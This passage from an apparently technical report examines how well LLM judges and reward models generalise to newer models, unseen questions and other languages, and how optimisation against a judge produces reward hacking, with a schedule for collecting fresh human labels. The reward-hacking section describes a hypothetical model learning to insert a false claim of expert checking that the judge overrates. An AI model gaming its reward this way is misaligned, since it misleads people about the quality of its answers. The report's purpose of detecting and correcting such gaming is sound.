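| | Older, then newer | 40.1% | 37.2% |
| Ministral-8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | Older | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| | Newer | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| | Older, then newer | 55.3% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
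| | Older | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| | Newer | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| | Older, then newer | 66.8% | 66.1% |

Judges trained on older models' answers were 1.6 to 5.5 points less accurate on newer models' answers. The untrained judges also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the newer answers are harder to grade, perhaps because their mistakes are less obvious. Singh and colleagues instead treat the drop as a failure to generalise.

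Retraining gives a better measure of what an outdated judge loses. Judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points when judging newer answers. With other training methods, the advantage ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points. On MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Training on older answers raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on newer answers by 25.7 points, compared with 30.0 for training on newer answers, so about 86% of the benefit carried over. The share was the same for Mistral-24B but only 47% for Llama-3.1-8B. A team that can't retrain immediately is therefore usually better off with an outdated trained judge than with an untrained one.

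### Older answers after retraining

A retrained judge may still have to grade older systems, for example to keep a leaderboard comparable over time. Switching to newer training answers caused at most a small loss of accuracy on older models' answers. The DPO judges' accuracy changed by +0.2, +0.7 and −2.3 points. Across all training methods, the change ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points on DeepScaleR and from −0.2 to +1.4 on MMLU-Pro.

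Two judges that are each right 57% of the time can still be wrong about different answers, so changing judges may shift a leaderboard. The team should run the new judge on all the old systems instead of combining verdicts from both judges.

### What continual training recovers

Singh and colleagues also trained the old judges further on newer answers, which takes less compute than retraining from scratch. On newer answers to new questions, this continual training raised accuracy by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0 for Ministral-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 for retraining. It therefore recovered at most about half of the gain from retraining, which contradicts their conclusion that it largely removes retraining's advantage.

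Continual training made one pass through the new answers while retraining made three, so the comparison somewhat favors retraining. More passes might have closed some of the gap. On these results, though, retraining from scratch is the safer choice when the judge has to grade newer models.

### Questions outside the training set

Third, Singh and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on new answers to questions from the training set with their accuracy on new answers to unseen questions. The DPO judges trained on older answers were 4.5, 4.6 and 8.0 points less accurate on the unseen questions. Those trained on newer answers were 2.8, 5.5 and 9.4 points less accurate, and the largest model had the biggest drop in both cases.

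The untrained judges' accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points between the two sets, so the unseen questions were not much harder. The trained judges had probably learned something about particular questions, such as the correct final answer, that helped them grade new solutions to the same problems. On MMLU-Pro, the losses ranged from 1.2 to 4.5 points.

A random split that puts the same questions in both the training and test sets would therefore overstate how well a trained judge will do on next month's questions. Mistral-24B scored 79.1% on newer models' answers to questions from its training set and 69.7% on their answers to unseen questions. If the team will always use the same fixed set of questions, the first figure applies, and training on those questions is an advantage.

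All these labels came from answer keys. With human preference labels, new questions may also mean new raters or different standards, which could make the losses larger.

### Transfer between languages

Some reward models transfer well. Wu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgments in one language and used them to improve a model's responses in another. They tested summarisation in six languages and dialogue in three. For each prompt, the model wrote several responses, and the reward model picked the best.

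On summaries, another language model preferred the picked responses to the original model's responses in 58.8% of comparisons, averaged over 30 pairs of different languages; 50% would mean no improvement. Translating the human judgments and training a new reward model in the target language did slightly worse, at 57.5%. People judged a subset of the language pairs and, in the best case, preferred the improved model more than 70% of the time.

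This transfer is easier than the one between Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3, because within each task raters answered the same question in every language and the underlying model already knew all the languages. The languages were also relatively well resourced. Wu and colleagues expect worse transfer where quality depends on culture.

Later evidence supports that caution. DIAL fitted a consensus of judges to all prompts, but it did not hold for the non-English ones. Reusing a reward model in a new language is a reasonable start, but the model should be checked against human labels in that language.

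### Whether broader training data helps

Training a reward model on many datasets should make the habits of any one dataset less useful to learn, because those habits differ between datasets. RMGAP offers some evidence for this. Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 26 million preference pairs and built on Llama-3.1-8B, picked the right response 46.6% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the developers' previous reward model, built on the same Llama model. The two differ in more than their data, so the comparison suggests that broader preferences help but doesn't prove it.

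Using data from the target domain can make a bigger difference. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. Llama-3.1-8B beat the human-written news summaries in 58.8% of comparisons with a reward model trained on human preferences about Reddit summaries, and in 80.2% after the researchers replaced the Reddit data with synthetic preferences about news summaries.

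But this doesn't show that the new reward model was better. Training the model to imitate the summaries in the synthetic data, without any reward model, gave a win rate of 83.4%. The synthetic preferences also always favoured a stronger model's summary over the human-written one. The test counted how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones, so the training taught the model to do what the test measured. The training also made the model's outputs much less varied, which a judge that grades one response at a time can't detect.

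The type of reward model may matter too. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that score-only reward models, which output a score and nothing else, perform worst on unfamiliar data. On some reasoning tasks, reward models that write a critique before scoring do better than score-only ones built on the same underlying model. In RMGAP, small score-only models did better than prompted models of similar size. Because the survey covers the correctness of reasoning and RMGAP covers style, a team should test both types on its own task.

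### Training a model against the judge

So far, the models being graded have not adapted to the judge. That changes when a team uses the judge's scores to choose among responses or as the reward in reinforcement learning. Both uses favour responses that the judge scores highly, including those it overrates, a problem called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Suppose a judge grades responses exactly as people do, except when a response contains one trick, such as a confident claim that an expert has checked the answer. The judge scores any response with the trick above all others, while people dislike it. If one response in 1,000 contains the trick, the judge agrees with people 99.9% of the time, and a random sample of 200 labelled responses has an 82% chance of including no examples of it.

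The team then generates several responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Responses generated per prompt | Kept responses that contain the trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Reinforcement learning can go further because it makes highly rewarded responses more common. Once a model has received the top reward for the trick a few times, it will use the trick more often, until most of its responses contain it. The judge's average score rises throughout, but the 99.9% agreement measured beforehand no longer applies to the responses the judge is grading.

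A score map that keeps higher scores higher can't solve this, because the response with the trick still comes first.

Real judges can be misled. GPT-4o-mini, for example, agreed with people far less often on LLMBar's misleading pairs than on ordinary ones. An optimiser can do more damage than such pairs because it finds whatever works against the particular judge.

Wu and colleagues' results also contain signs of over-optimisation. Models optimised with a reward model from another language sometimes beat those optimised with a same-language reward model, and this happened much more often when independent judges scored the outputs than when the target language's own reward model did. The researchers suggest that a same-language reward model may favour certain words, which a model writing in that language can exploit but a model writing in another language rarely uses. A simple count of words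 also predicted the scores slightly better when reward models graded their own language, explaining 65% of the variance compared with 63%, but this small difference is only weak support.

Some optimisation against a reward model is still useful. In the same study, models that had moved further from their starting point did not have clearly lower win rates, so there was no sign of over-optimisation. That risk is probably higher when the reward is noisier. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that reward models which grade each step of a solution can lead to severe reward hacking during reinforcement learning, even though they often work well for choosing among finished answers.

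### When to collect fresh labels

Wu and colleagues advise collecting new preference data periodically to avoid over-optimisation. How often this is needed depends on how fast the graded responses change, so it makes sense to collect new labels after events that change the responses, as well as on a regular schedule.

| Event | Responses for people to label | What to do with the labels |
|---|---|---|
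| Before optimisation starts | 200 random responses | Fit the correction and measure the starting error |
| At each saved version during training, or when the judge's average score rises by 0.25 points on a five-point scale | 100 random responses from the current version, and 20 to 50 of those with the highest scores | Compare the judge's average error with the starting error, and look for new tricks |
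| A new model to grade | 100 to 200 of its responses | Test the old correction and refit it if it fails |
| New kinds of question | 100 to 200 responses to those questions | Test the judge separately on them |
| A new version of the judge | None if the old labels still fit the task, apart from a small check | Run the new judge on the labelled items and refit |

Reading the highest-scoring responses is the quickest way to find a trick. If 23% of the responses kept as the highest-scoring of 256 contain it, a sample of 20 of them has a 99% chance of including at least one. But the team can estimate the judge's average error only from the random sample. If the differences between judge and human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, comparing 100 random responses with the original 200 gives a margin of error of about ±0.19 points, so the team can detect an increase of a quarter of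 a point fairly often, but not reliably.

If the judge's average score has risen but the human average has not, the team should pause the optimisation. It can add the overrated responses to the preference data as the rejected responses in new pairs, retrain the reward model, and restart the optimisation from a version saved before such responses became common. Fitting a new score map would correct the reported average, but training would still reward such responses.

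A second judge from another model family can give a cheap early warning between rounds of human labelling. If its scores stop rising while the training judge's scores keep rising, people should look at the latest responses without waiting for the next scheduled check. The two judges may share some weaknesses, so human labels are still needed even when the judges agree. The final result should come from people's ratings of the finished model's responses, on prompts that the team did not use for training or for choosing which version to keep.
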